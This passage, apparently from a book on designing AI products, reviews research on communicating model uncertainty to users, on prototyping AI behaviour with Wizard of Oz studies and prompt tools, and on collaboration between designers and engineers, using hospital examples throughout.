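A team could treat several things as a language model's confidence, including the probability the model gives to each word it produces. That probability reflects how likely the word is to come next, rather than how likely the text is to be true. A model may split its probability between several wordings of a correct answer, or put nearly all of it on a familiar wrong answer.

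The team could instead ask the model for a percentage, or rely on hedges such as "probably". But the model generates these as text too, and they may not match how often answers with that percentage or hedge are right. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) argues that training on human feedback can encourage overconfident answers, because it penalises expressions of uncertainty.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, measured the mismatch between how confident a model's wording is and how often it is right on factual questions. They used people's ratings of thousands of phrases to convert a model's wording into a confidence score. On a hard set of questions, of which GPT-5 mini got about 20% right, its ordinary wording had a calibration error of 48 points. Telling it to hedge when unsure reduced the error to 34 points, and asking for a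 percentage reduced it to 29. On an easier set, hedges had an error of 21 points, compared with 32 for percentages. Newer models may do better or worse, so a team has to measure the model it uses on its own kind of question.

Better calibrated confidence may not help users find an AI's mistakes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out of 24. GPT-4.1's word probabilities averaged 97% for the piece it chose, but it was right only 53% of the time. When the researchers asked it to estimate a probability for every piece, the chosen one averaged 55%, close to its actual accuracy. Yet by either measure, a right choice had higher confidence than a wrong one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

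Similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50%, but the model's uncertainty barely rose, because it tended to put most of its probability on one look-alike instead of dividing it among several. The hospital's agent could confuse two clinics with similar names in the same way, and its confidence score would not warn the nurse.

### When a range changes the decision

Suppose a follow-up call takes one unit of staff time and prevents an emergency that would take nine. For a patient whose risk of an emergency is *p*, calling saves 9*p* units on average, so it saves more time than it takes when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. If calls prevented only half of emergencies, the threshold would double to about 22%.

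A patient with an 8% risk falls below the 11% threshold, since calling her would save 0.72 units and cost one. If the range around her score is 7% to 9%, more information wouldn't change the decision, because every plausible value is below the threshold. If the range is 3% to 13%, her true risk may be above 11%, so the nurse has a reason to find out more.

The nurse shouldn't spend long checking, though. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 3% or 13%, and a check would show which. At 13%, a call saves 9 × 0.13 − 1 = 0.17 units, and at 3% the nurse rightly doesn't call. The check is therefore worth half of 0.17, or 0.085 units. If a unit is a 12-minute call, that is about one minute, which is enough to look for a missing test result but not to arrange a new test. This estimate is usually too high, because values near 8% tend to be more likely than 3% or 13%.

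The choice of range can also change what a nurse does. Bhatt and colleagues worry that ranges covering 95% of the probability may be so wide that doctors stop trusting the model and always override it. They suggest that showing only the middle half of the probability might suit some tasks better. But the uncertainty is the same either way. If it follows a bell curve, a range of 3% to 13% shrinks to roughly 6% to 10%. The nurse would then see no reason to check, because the range no longer reaches the 11% threshold, even though there is still about one chance in nine that the patient's risk is above it.

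A designer could spare nurses this comparison by sorting patients into "call", "check first" and "no call needed", with the numbers one tap away. This seems sensible for a busy ward, but it hides the hospital's judgement that an emergency is nine times as bad as a call. Somebody would have to revisit that judgement when staffing changes.

According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), giving a range instead of a single number generally doesn't reduce trust, except perhaps when the range is very wide, as with some projections of Covid deaths. Even so, experts often fear that admitting uncertainty will damage their credibility. The research was about trust in scientists and other human communicators, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

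### "I'm not sure, but"

Chatbots usually express uncertainty in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested such wording in a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often, and got more questions right. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues attributed the improvement to participants accepting fewer wrong answers, though participants still accepted some.

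Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had similar but weaker effects, which could have been due to chance. This suggests that the first person works better but doesn't prove it, since a significant effect and a non-significant one may not differ much. Microsoft has included first-person hedges in its design guidance, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and that teams should test them with their own users.

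Small differences in how a product words its uncertainty may greatly change how often people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on 68% of answers that began "I would answer it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% of those with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between 68% and 52% may be chance, but the drop to 4% is too large for that. At 4%, the hedge has almost the same effect as withholding the answer.

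People interpret percentages in different ways, even though percentages look more exact. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed eight chatbot users some designs for confidence indicators. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One woman took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during a single interview.

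A product could reduce the confusion by writing "about 85 in 100 answers like this are right", if someone has measured that rate. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users for the same project, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways they checked an answer.

### Cues that work on right and wrong answers alike

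Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's right or wrong answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. A sign of high confidence raised people's ratings of accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Being right raised the ratings by almost exactly the same amount, and both effects were small.

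Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to their trust. They only rated one screenshot and had no decision to make, so the study can't show how much people would rely on such labels in practice.

Three other experiments from 2026 came closer to measuring appropriate reliance, because they recorded separately how often people accepted right and wrong outputs.

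In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and another saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third group saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and a fourth saw the answer with doubtful words shaded red. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

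Poelitz and colleagues had five groups, 210 people in total, judge recorded moves from their puzzle. Most of the moves were wrong. One group saw the board and the AI's original messages, which were often vague. The other four groups saw only messages. One read the original messages, and another read messages that also described the chosen piece precisely. The last two groups read these more precise messages with hedges added to some moves. For one of them, the researchers hedged only moves they knew were wrong, about half of the mistakes. For the other, they added hedges wherever the model's uncertainty was high.

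In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a different response to uncertainty, having the assistant ask the user questions before answering. They gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a door lock, and half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. Each person received three plans, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

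| Task | What people saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| | Score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| | Score for each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| | Doubtful words shaded | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |
| Puzzle | Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| | Original message, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.7 |
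| | Precise description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| | Description, with hedges on known mistakes | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| | Description, with hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 9.9 |
| Everyday plans | No clarifying questions | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| | Two clarifying questions | 76% | 52% | 24 |

The tasks are too different to compare with one another, but within each task a better display should widen the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Shading doubtful words didn't widen it, because acceptance of both rose by about six points. Half of the answers were wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out and people's accuracy stayed at about 65%. Overall agreement with the AI rose significantly, from 67% to 73%, which is probably the opposite of what a designer would want from red warning marks.

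Scores for each reasoning step hardly changed what people accepted, but they made people check less. Participants followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They also felt less confident in their own answers and were no more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself.

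The experiment found no significant evidence that any display changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones, although the single score for the whole answer looks worst in the table. The displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers obtained the scores, so the results can't isolate the effect of detail. The scores came from GPT-4o mini, an old model whose overconfidence the researchers deliberately left uncorrected, so better scores might have helped.

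The lack of benefit seems to conflict with the improvement Kim and colleagues found. One possible reason is that people have become more sceptical. Many participants in the later experiment checked answers even without a display, because chatbots had misled them before. The questions were also hard, and one participant who reported checking everything carefully still got only half of them right.

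Clarifying questions had a similar effect to the shading. People who had answered them reviewed each plan for an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted more plans of both kinds. Some of the increase in acceptance was justified, because the plans now suited their preferences better. But they accepted 60% of plans with a mistake in a part that a question had covered, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. They may have assumed that the assistant had dealt with installation because they had just discussed it. Their trust ratings didn't change, so a team that measured only trust would have missed the problem.

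### Putting the cue in the right place

In the puzzle, hedging the known mistakes helped people about as much as seeing the board, but no product could do this, since a product that could identify its wrong answers could correct them instead. When hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, 69% of them fell on wrong moves. Random hedging would have done nearly as well, because about 64% of all moves were wrong. People sensibly accepted hedged moves less often, so hedges misplaced on right moves cut acceptance of those moves from 87% to 49%.

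Precise description is less ambitious, easier to copy, and needs no estimate of uncertainty. In the puzzle study, it reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and barely reduced acceptance of right ones. This supports showing nurses the booking system's own confirmation instead of the agent's "appointment booked". A nurse who knows that the patient lives near a different clinic can then spot the mistake, however confident the model was. The effect may be smaller among people with other work to do, because the study's participants were judging recordings.

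When an answer is long, users also need to know which parts to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people read long generated texts and found that doubts could concern a single date, a whole passage or a contradiction between two sentences. Their tool marks such places and ranks them by how much they need checking. For each one, it explains what may be wrong and suggests what to do, such as searching for a source or asking the model to clarify.

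Eighteen people then prepared two generated texts for a teammate, one with U-Lens and one with a label on each sentence showing low, medium or high support. They could make only five checks per text. With U-Lens, they wasted an average of 0.13 of those checks on passages without errors, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and found the work less demanding. Their judgements were right 72.5% of the time, against 62.5% with the labels, but this difference wasn't significant. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real improvement.

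The texts came from a small model, and the researchers had left out those that were nearly flawless. Marks would be much less reliable in a more accurate text. Suppose a tool marks 80% of false statements and 10% of true ones. In a text with 30 false statements out of 100, it marks 24 false ones and seven true ones. If only two are false, it marks one or two of them and about ten true ones. As models improve, a larger share of the marks will be false alarms unless the tool improves too.

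Marks can also draw attention away from the unmarked text. One participant said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Others felt their reading had become fragmented. A hospital that used such marks would still need someone to read a sample of the unmarked text.

Warren and colleagues propose that labels should err on the side of low confidence, because trust fell especially sharply after a confident answer turned out to be wrong. This might protect a product's reputation, but it probably would not help users. If answers labelled "low confidence" are usually right, nurses will learn to ignore the label. A sharp loss of trust after a confident mistake may also be the right reaction. Their other proposals, such as explaining what a score means and showing the relevant excerpt from a source, seem more promising but rest mainly on what the eight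 interviewees asked for.

The hospital could avoid displaying confidence at all by passing doubtful cases to a person. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that makes no prediction when it estimates more than a 5% chance of being wrong, and refers the case to a doctor. The message sorter could likewise leave doubtful messages unlabelled for a nurse to read. This depends on good calibration, because an underconfident sorter would pass on too many messages and an overconfident one would mislabel some that it should have passed on.

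The hospital could test whichever design it prefers on old messages whose correct labels it knows. Nurses would see some right labels and some wrong ones, with and without the cue, and the team would count how often they accepted each kind. To get enough mistakes, the team might have to make half of the labels wrong. Nurses would soon notice this, and would probably be more watchful in the test than on a ward where the sorter is nearly always right.

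## How can designers prototype behaviour they cannot predict?

The hospital can test its displays on old messages because it already has a sorter to label them. Earlier in a project there may be no model, so the designer has to imitate one. The dental clinic's designer could imitate her booking page with linked pictures, but pictures of an AI product are a poor guide to what it will do.

### Why a drawn screen flatters the AI

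Suppose the designer mocks up the hospital's chat window for patients. A patient asks to move Tuesday's appointment, and the assistant replies in two lines with three free slots. Because the designer wrote both sides of the conversation, the assistant understands the question, answers it correctly and keeps its reply short enough to fit the window. Patients who try this prototype can tell her whether they would like an assistant that behaves this way, but not whether they would like the real one, which may misunderstand them, give wrong answers or write replies that don't fit.

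Using real model output in a prototype doesn't help a designer much if she picks the best of it. In *PromptInfuser*, Petridis, Terry and Cai (2023) watched 14 professional designers draw an app in one program and write the AI's prompt in another, which was how designers usually worked. Twelve started with the screens and based the layout on ideal content they had made up. Later they pasted in model output they liked, usually from a single run and at most from three. If a model gives a usable reply 70% of the time, a designer who keeps the best of three has a 97% chance of getting a usable one (1 − 0.3³), so her prototype will rarely show that the model fails 30% of the time.

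### A person behind the curtain

In a *Wizard of Oz* test, a person secretly plays the machine. According to *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024), Erdmann and Neal tested a self-service airline ticket kiosk this way in 1971. Kelley named the method in 1983, while simulating a calendar that people could operate in ordinary language. More recently, Liang and colleagues used a mock agent for holiday bookings and told participants about the deception at the end.

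At the hospital, a receptionist in the next room could type the assistant's replies. Without a model, the team would learn what patients ask, how they phrase it, and whether they want to approve a booking before it happens. But the receptionist can read bad spelling and knows that two clinics have similar names, so patients would be trying out an assistant with a human's understanding. Operators in these "Wizard of Oz" studies rarely correct for this. *Wizard of Errors* (Jansen and Colombo, 2022) cites a review in which only 3.7% of Wizard of Oz studies with robots included deliberate errors.

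Jansen and Colombo built a tool that helps the wizard make mistakes on purpose. Their example was a kitchen worktop that recognises ingredients through a camera. Before the test, the designer fills in a table with four kinds of error for each ingredient. For oats, a *similarity* error might be flour and a *wild* error carrots. A *segmentation* error comes from picking out the wrong part of the picture, and in a *no-recognition* error the system gives no answer. The designer also sets a target accuracy, and the tool shows the running accuracy during the test.

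Ten design students, all with some experience of machine learning, played the wizard for a video of someone adding twelve ingredients. They hesitated to make mistakes at first and averaged 59% accuracy when the target was 50%. With a target of 70%, they averaged 69%. They mostly chose similarity errors and hardly any wild ones, because an absurd answer felt unnatural. They got coconut oil wrong 85% of the time, compared with 32% for the other ingredients. One student explained that they had never used it, so the students were in effect simulating a person unfamiliar with the ingredient. They also gave their correct answers higher confidence, although a real model can be just as confident when it is wrong.

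No users took part, so the study can't show whether planned errors make users' reactions more realistic. A computer could choose the errors at random, which would stop the wizard from making only sensible ones, but real failures aren't random. If the hospital's sorter often fails on photographed notes and almost never on typed messages, a wizard who spreads the same number of mistakes evenly will give nurses the wrong idea of when to be careful. The team can learn the real pattern of errors only from a real model.

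### Real models, borrowed or home-made

Subramonyam, Seifert and Adar object in *ProtoAI* that prototyping tools treat AI as a black box. Designers have to explore a model in one program and draw the interface in another. ProtoAI puts the model's real output into the interface design, so that a designer can see where the model fails and revise the screen. The hospital's designer might otherwise invent a list of ten messages, three of them urgent. If she used the sorter's labels for one real morning, she might find sixty messages with two marked urgent, including one about parking that was mislabelled. But as Petridis and colleagues point out, engineers have to supply the model first.

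Feng and McDonald had designers train the models themselves. After the short lesson with dog photographs, the 27 practitioners had about 75 minutes to plan a photographic food diary and prepare a presentation about it. They received 300 photographs of food, which the researchers had labelled in three ways: as healthy or unhealthy, by course, and by five food groups. Training a model typically took less than 30 seconds, so the practitioners could try all three sets of labels.

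Comparing the versions led practitioners to treat the choice of labels as a design question. Many rejected "healthy" and "unhealthy" because the right answer depends on who is eating, and nobody wanted to label food by course. One noticed that only 14 of the photographs showed fruit and wondered whether a hundred more would make the model more accurate. Another saw that some training pictures were dark or too close up, and wanted the app to show people how to take better ones. Usefully, two concluded within an afternoon that AI didn't suit the app at all.

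The training tool also misled many practitioners. For each photograph, it showed a bar and a percentage for every category, and they read "100% protein" as the share of the plate that was protein, when it was the model's confidence in the label. Twenty-two practitioners based their own screens on these bars, and 17 copied the chart directly, so people using the diary could easily have made the same mistake.

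Feng, Coppock and McDonald (2023) analysed the presentations in *How Do UX Practitioners Communicate AI as a Design Material?* Practitioners had said that accuracy was the most important thing to tell colleagues, but none of them reported it directly in their presentations. The tool kept its accuracy figures in an advanced menu, and several people who opened the menu didn't understand them. A few assumed that the app could also estimate the food's weight, though the labels didn't include weight. The practitioners did expect a live demonstration to help them talk to engineers and executives. Everyone in the study used the tool, so the study can't show how they would have done without it.

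### Writing behaviour in words

A designer can turn a language model into a translator or a recipe finder by changing the prompt, whereas a classifier trained on 300 photographs can do only one thing. For a translator, she might write a few English sentences with their French equivalents, add a new English sentence, and let the model continue. Engineers call such samples *few-shot examples*. For *Prompt-based Prototyping with Large Language Models* (2022), Jiang, Olson and colleagues interviewed eleven practitioners during a three-week sprint and a workshop, and found that prompting let a much wider range of people prototype with machine learning and made the work faster.

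*Content-Centric Prototyping of Generative AI Applications* (Subramonyam, Dieber and colleagues, 2024), later retitled *Prototyping with Prompts*, reports on 13 prototyping sessions held in the United States and India between June and August 2023. Each session brought together a designer, an engineer and a product manager, and none of the 39 participants had built a generative AI application before. The teams had 60 to 70 minutes to prototype a tool that a fictional agency would use to write marketing text for Instagram. They worked in MakerSuite, a Google program for writing and testing prompts.

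One designer said, "I don't even know where to begin, to be honest." In most sessions the product manager took charge, and every team consulted Google's chatbot Bard about how marketing works. Bard's outline of how a client approves an advertisement was much simpler than any real approval process, but it gave one team something to correct.

The teams began their prompts in five ways. One team told the model to act as a creative marketing specialist, and three started with a plain request to see what came back. Two designed a template with slots for details such as tone. Most took an existing advertisement, worked out what made it effective, such as surprise or humour, and adjusted the prompt until the model produced something similar. Many also wrote few-shot examples for different platforms or age groups. Teams mixed these approaches as the sessions went on.

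Subramonyam and colleagues call this *content-centric* prototyping, because the teams used example text at every stage. They derived instructions from it, tested prompts with it, and compared the model's output against it. Designers, engineers and product managers can also all read and criticise an advertisement. To see whether a prompt was general enough, one team swapped American football for tennis in a campaign request. Another team changed the customer's age, and the designer concluded that the model didn't understand age. The engineer suspected that the few-shot examples were the cause and suggested removing them.

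The teams couldn't predict the effects of small changes in wording and found it hard to trace a bad sentence to its cause. The model also added things nobody had requested, such as prizes for a competition. The instructions may have caused some of the trouble. One product manager asked for at least 100 characters and complained that the model ignored this when it produced 174, although 174 met the request. One designer had a prompt that worked well using only examples, but was uneasy about releasing it because "we didn't really understand why" it worked.

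The other main problem was *overfitting*, which usually means that a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Here, teams fitted their designs too closely to the examples they had. In the first five sessions, the researchers supplied a detailed example about a beauty product, and most teams built a tool for selling that product. The researchers then added more varied examples, including a clothing brand, and later teams built more general tools. In another session, the model generated new examples from a single original, and the product manager noticed that they all resembled it.

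Teams also wrote their assumptions about people into the prompts. One designer imagined an advertisement for men showing someone covered in mud after a hard day's work, and doubted that the same approach would suit women. Users of the finished tool can't see such assumptions because the prompt is hidden. The hospital could make a similar mistake by basing its assistant's prompt on five messages from retired patients who each have one appointment and write fluent English.

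The participants were beginners who had about an hour to work on a task the researchers had set, with no marketing specialist present. The models date from 2023, and current ones follow instructions far better, but *Humanity's First Exam* showed, by rewording questions, that models are still sensitive to wording.

### Prompts inside the drawing

MakerSuite shows a model's text on its own, but users will see that text alongside other parts of an interface. Petridis and colleagues built PromptInfuser, which connects prompts to interface mockups inside the drawing program Figma. A designer can draw a search box, some result boxes and a button, then link the boxes to a prompt. Pressing the button runs the model on the text in the search box and fills in the result boxes.

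Each of the 14 designers spent half an hour on one app with PromptInfuser and half an hour on another with separate programs. One app suggested holidays and the other recipes. With PromptInfuser, they went back and forth between the prompt and the screen. One designer asked for two recipes but kept getting three or four, which broke the layout. The designer said that in a separate editor they would have ignored the extra recipes and copied the correct part.

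Thirteen of the 14 preferred PromptInfuser. They rated its prototypes at 6.21 out of 7 for communicating a product idea, compared with 4.64 for the separate programs, and thought it better for foreseeing interface problems. They did not find it significantly better for judging whether an idea was feasible, and an apparent advantage with unusual inputs narrowly missed significance. These results seem about right for a tool that exposes mistakes when they spoil the layout, but not when they fit it, as the wrong clinic's address would.

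For *Canvil*, Feng, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 designers who worked on products with language models at a large technology company. Most couldn't change the model's behaviour themselves. One who wanted to see summaries of 50, 100 and 150 characters had to ask engineers to produce and send them. Another said that an exchange like this could take a couple of weeks, which is far too slow for the kind of conversation with a material that Schön described.

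Canvil is a form in Figma that holds the model's instructions beside the drawings. It has separate fields for the model's character, its audience, the steps it should follow, how it should handle sensitive or off-topic requests, and examples. A designer can duplicate the form, change one field and compare the replies. At the hospital, she might change the audience from "patients" to "patients over 75 who rarely use a computer". She should run both versions several times before concluding that the change made a difference.

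Seventeen designers in six groups tried Canvil and revised their instructions and screens together. Feng and colleagues stress that the end product is a user experience, not a prompt. A model may be as cheerful as its instructions require and still irritate a patient waiting for test results, so the team has to test it with users as well as check whether it follows them. The researchers used Canvil to explore how designers might work and deliberately did not compare it with other tools. The study shows that designers can shape a model this way, but not that their products improve.

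### Agents that have to choose their moment

In PromptInfuser, the model runs when someone presses a button. Other agents follow a person's work and decide when to speak, so whether a comment is useful may depend on when it comes. Gmeiner, Holstein and Martelaro (2025) describe their attempts to prototype such an agent in *Prototyping Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz*. Their agent, SocraBot, watches the screen and listens while someone designs an engine bracket, and offers questions and tips.

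The researchers had recordings of 15 earlier sessions in which human experts sent the advice. They first had a model write its own message for each moment when an expert had sent one, and put the two messages side by side in a table. The model's messages read well, but without seeing what the person had just tried, the researchers couldn't judge whether the messages would have helped.

They then built a tool for *counterfactual replay*. The researcher plays a recording, stops it at any point, and has the model write a message based on everything so far. She can change the instructions and run the same moment again. Replays showed that when asked for suggestions, the model gave advice about the bracket but never about the software. The researchers replaced one long prompt with three shorter ones, and the messages came much closer to what they wanted.

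A recorded person can't react to a new message. If the hospital replayed an old phone call with its assistant in the receptionist's place, the patient would still respond to what the receptionist had said. Gmeiner and colleagues therefore moved on to a hybrid Wizard of Oz test with ten new participants, in which the model wrote the messages and a researcher decided when to request one and whether to send it.

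In the first round, the model often misidentified what the participant was doing and so gave irrelevant advice. For the second round, the researchers used a separate prompt to identify the participant's activity and let the wizard correct the result before the model wrote any advice. The average quality score for the finished brackets, out of five, was 1.0 for five people without support, 1.6 for the five participants in the first round and 4.4 for the five in the second.

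This is a striking improvement, but the wizard overrode about half of the model's judgements in the second round, so the 4.4 is a result for the model and a knowledgeable human together. SocraBot alone would probably have done worse. The wizard was also one of the researchers and had the whole first round to practise. The trial is better evidence of where the fault lay, because the model wrote good messages once it had correct information about what the person was doing.

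A team designing an agent that operates websites can also run the prototype on a real site. Liang and colleagues built AgentUXlab, which lets people describe an agent's steps without writing code and then watch it work in a browser. Fourteen people, only one of them a designer by job title, used it to prototype an agent that orders from a coffee chain. Some designs that had looked sensible were unpleasant once they ran. One participant had the agent report everything it did and got "way too much text". Another made it ask the customer for lots of input, then decided this was too much work. A third was uncomfortable when the agent entered the account's password without asking.

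The participants were judging their own prototypes, and they wanted to see more of the agent's workings than they thought customers would. They also used a real account with payment details attached. A hospital would do better to test on a copy of its booking system with invented patients, since the agent could cancel a real patient's scan.

### Has prompting solved prototyping?

Designers can now build a working AI prototype in an afternoon, which most could not do in 2017, but it is still hard to know how far to trust it. Suppose the patients' assistant answers all five questions correctly in a demonstration. An assistant that fails one time in ten would do this 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If 10,000 patients then asked it one question each, about 1,000 would get a bad answer. An assistant that fails 40% of the time would still get all five right about once in 13 demonstrations. As with the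 random sample of routine messages, the team would need about 300 correct answers in a row to be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

This calculation assumes that the test questions resemble what patients will ask and that nobody used them to write the prompt. If the designer rewords her instructions until five examples work, their success is little evidence that others will. She could write the prompt with one set of real messages and keep another set unread until she has finished. If she then corrects the prompt after seeing the second set, she needs a third to test the new version.

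Test results also apply to only one version of a model, and Gmeiner and colleagues note that frequent updates may alter a system's behaviour. Suppose the sorter labels 280 of 300 saved messages correctly before an update and 283 afterwards. The update could have corrected 15 labels and made 12 others wrong. If most of those 12 messages are in Spanish, the product has become worse for patients who write in Spanish, despite the higher average. The hospital should compare the labels message by message before switching to the new version. It could test an agent in the same way by reusing recorded sessions, although somebody would have to read the new replies.

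Sessions with SocraBot and AgentUXlab lasted roughly 60 to 90 minutes. Tests that short can't show what nurses will do after three months, when they may have stopped reading the agent's messages carefully, or how a system that keeps learning from them will have changed. To find out, the hospital would have to give the real system to a few nurses for a few months, while someone monitors it and can switch it off.

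## What replaces the handoff between designers and engineers?

If the hospital lets a few nurses use the real system for months, it needs both a designer and an engineer to stay on the project. The dental clinic's designer could send off her screens and start something else because the engineers could build what she had drawn. With AI, designers and engineers have more to work out together, and several research groups have studied how they do it.

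### Why a clean division fails

Software companies usually divide work by *separation of concerns*. Each group builds its own part, hides the details from the others, and agrees with them only on how the parts connect. For the booking page, the parts connected at the screen, so the designer didn't need to know how the database stored appointments, and the engineers didn't need to have listened to the phone calls.

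Work on the hospital's message sorter is harder to divide between designers and engineers. Suppose the engineers label 5,000 old messages "urgent", "routine" or "wrong department" and train a model on them. At 20 seconds a message, the labelling takes about 28 hours. The designer then learns that nurses want a fourth pile, "answer today". Somebody has to reread every message labelled "urgent" or "routine" before the engineers can retrain the model. If the designer had chosen the four piles at the start without the engineers, she might have picked a distinction the model can't make, because patients who ask for more tablets often don't say when theirs run out.

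With a general-purpose language model, adding the pile may take only another line in the prompt. The team still has to agree on what belongs in it and relabel its test messages.

For *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, Subramonyam, Im and colleagues interviewed 21 engineers, designers, data scientists and managers at 14 organisations. They had first collected 280 recommendations from published guidelines on AI products, and found that these covered what teams should achieve but not how designers and engineers should work together.

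The handoff failed in both directions. At one company, the AI team devised a detailed scheme for tagging media and asked a designer to fit it into a voice assistant. The tags meant little to users and didn't suit the assistant's limits on wording, so the model needed extensive rework. At another company, an engineer who received a detailed design document thought it was "garbage" because it didn't reflect how anyone would build the system.

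The engineer's complaint could have come from any software project. The tagging case is better evidence that AI differs from other software, because improving the on-screen wording required changes to the model. Schedules also keep designers and engineers from working together. One engineer said that designers complained about joining late but were too busy when invited early. A manager thought it absurd to stop AI research until someone had found a human need for it.

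### Designers who knew little of the mathematics

In their 2018 study, Yang and colleagues interviewed 13 designers and user researchers with at least four years' experience with products that use machine learning. Nine had worked on products with more than a billion users. Almost all said they knew very little about how machine learning works, and only one had taken a course in it, but they didn't think this held them back.

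The designers had a designerly understanding of machine learning. They described it by what it could do for someone, such as recognising what a user is trying to do, and tied each description to a familiar product. Their examples included autocorrect and Clippy, the animated paper clip that offered unwanted help in Microsoft Office. One designer carried several voice assistants around to compare how they responded to the same request. The designers who knew the most examples seemed to be the most successful.

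Yang and colleagues reconstructed a three-stage process. *Concept development* came before any formal project. Designers studied records of how people used an existing product, formed a rough idea, and took it to a data scientist. One designer would ask the data scientist for a gut feeling, from one to ten, about whether the idea was possible. The two sides went back and forth until they had a goal that seemed feasible and worth pursuing.

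In the second stage, *interaction design and assessment*, designers worked on the screens while engineers built the system. The designers checked whether users could give the system useful labels, make sense of its output and recover from its errors. When the design was mature enough, they handed it to the developers who build the visible part of a product. This handoff still happened, but it came after a long period of joint work.

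The third stage, *release and continued refinement*, is the easiest to lose when designers leave early. One team's classifier was very good at predicting which messages were important, but most users never turned it on or soon turned it off. They said they hardly knew what was important themselves, so they doubted that software could identify it. The designers replaced the single category with several that anyone could recognise, such as promotional material. The new version used the same technology and was very successful.

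None of the 13 designers had followed a product from first idea to release, so the researchers pieced the full process together from partial accounts. Only designers at large companies focused on AI described the first stage. The researchers didn't hear from data scientists, who might have remembered those gut feelings differently.

### The price of an idea

Yildirim and colleagues' six workshops with practitioners from the consulting company Accenture give a less favourable picture of the early stages. Designers usually joined after data scientists had shown that an algorithm could work, so the data scientists were handing work to them. The practitioners were also on the research team, so they were partly analysing their own work.

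These designers found uses for AI at three levels. At the *interface* level, they had workers confirm the system's classification of an unusual financial transaction instead of entering one themselves. At the *service* level, they noticed that pharmaceutical scientists kept leaving a decision-support tool to look up clinical trials on other websites, so they brought that data into the tool. At the *whole-system* level, they redefined the job of nurses who had been checking the links an AI system found between diagnoses and treatments. The team began to treat the nurses as "AI curators" who trained and maintained the system, which made the work more satisfying and improved what the system learned.

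The designers thought they contributed most at the service and system levels. Their main difficulty was showing that an idea was worth the effort of building it. Suppose a shortcut saves each of the hospital's 12 nurses two minutes a day. Over a year of 250 working days, that adds up to 100 hours. If the shortcut needs a new model that takes an engineer three months, or about 500 hours, to build, it will take five years to save that much time. Larger changes, such as better decisions or more satisfying work, may be far more valuable, but the designers found that value hard to estimate without building something first.

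They sorted ideas roughly by cost. The cheapest used the existing model and data, others needed new data, and the most expensive also needed a new model. Beyond that, most had little idea what a feature would cost, so they often kept ideas to themselves. General-purpose language models have probably made many ideas cheaper, because fewer now need a new model, but the hospital would still have to pay for testing and access to data.

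Working in the same place as data scientists helped, and so did a few boundary objects. One was a service blueprint, a chart with a row for each person or system involved in a service. The designers added a row for data, and a data scientist said it made a huge difference to see where the data came in. Another was a sketch of a screen with a note on the source of each item. At the hospital, a designer might draw a box for "current medicines" and an engineer might write "from insurance claims" beside it. They would then realise that the box shows which medicines the patient has collected, which she may not be taking.

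Collaboration can also begin when a designer joins the data scientists. In BBVA AI Factory's *Experience Design in the Machine Learning Era*, a designer at the bank's data analysis centre describes bringing user experience into data scientists' work on predictive models and recommender systems, and reviewing design teams' work with future uses of AI in mind. According to Yang and colleagues, however, a 2017 study in which Girardin and Lathia examined their own organisation seemed to support speculation that data scientists would reduce the need for designers. People describing their own workplace can show where designers and data scientists work together, but they are not well placed to judge whether another arrangement would work better.

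### Making the model and the interface in one session

In their 2021 study, Subramonyam and colleagues wanted to see what would happen if neither profession went first. They paired ten designers with ten AI engineers and gave each pair two and a half hours to design a feature for clearing unwanted photos from a phone. The pairs received descriptions of four invented users, including a parent and a business traveller, with 15 recent photos for each. They worked through seven steps:

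1. Find places where AI could help these users (25 minutes).
2. Decide how the model would do this and what data it would need (20 minutes).
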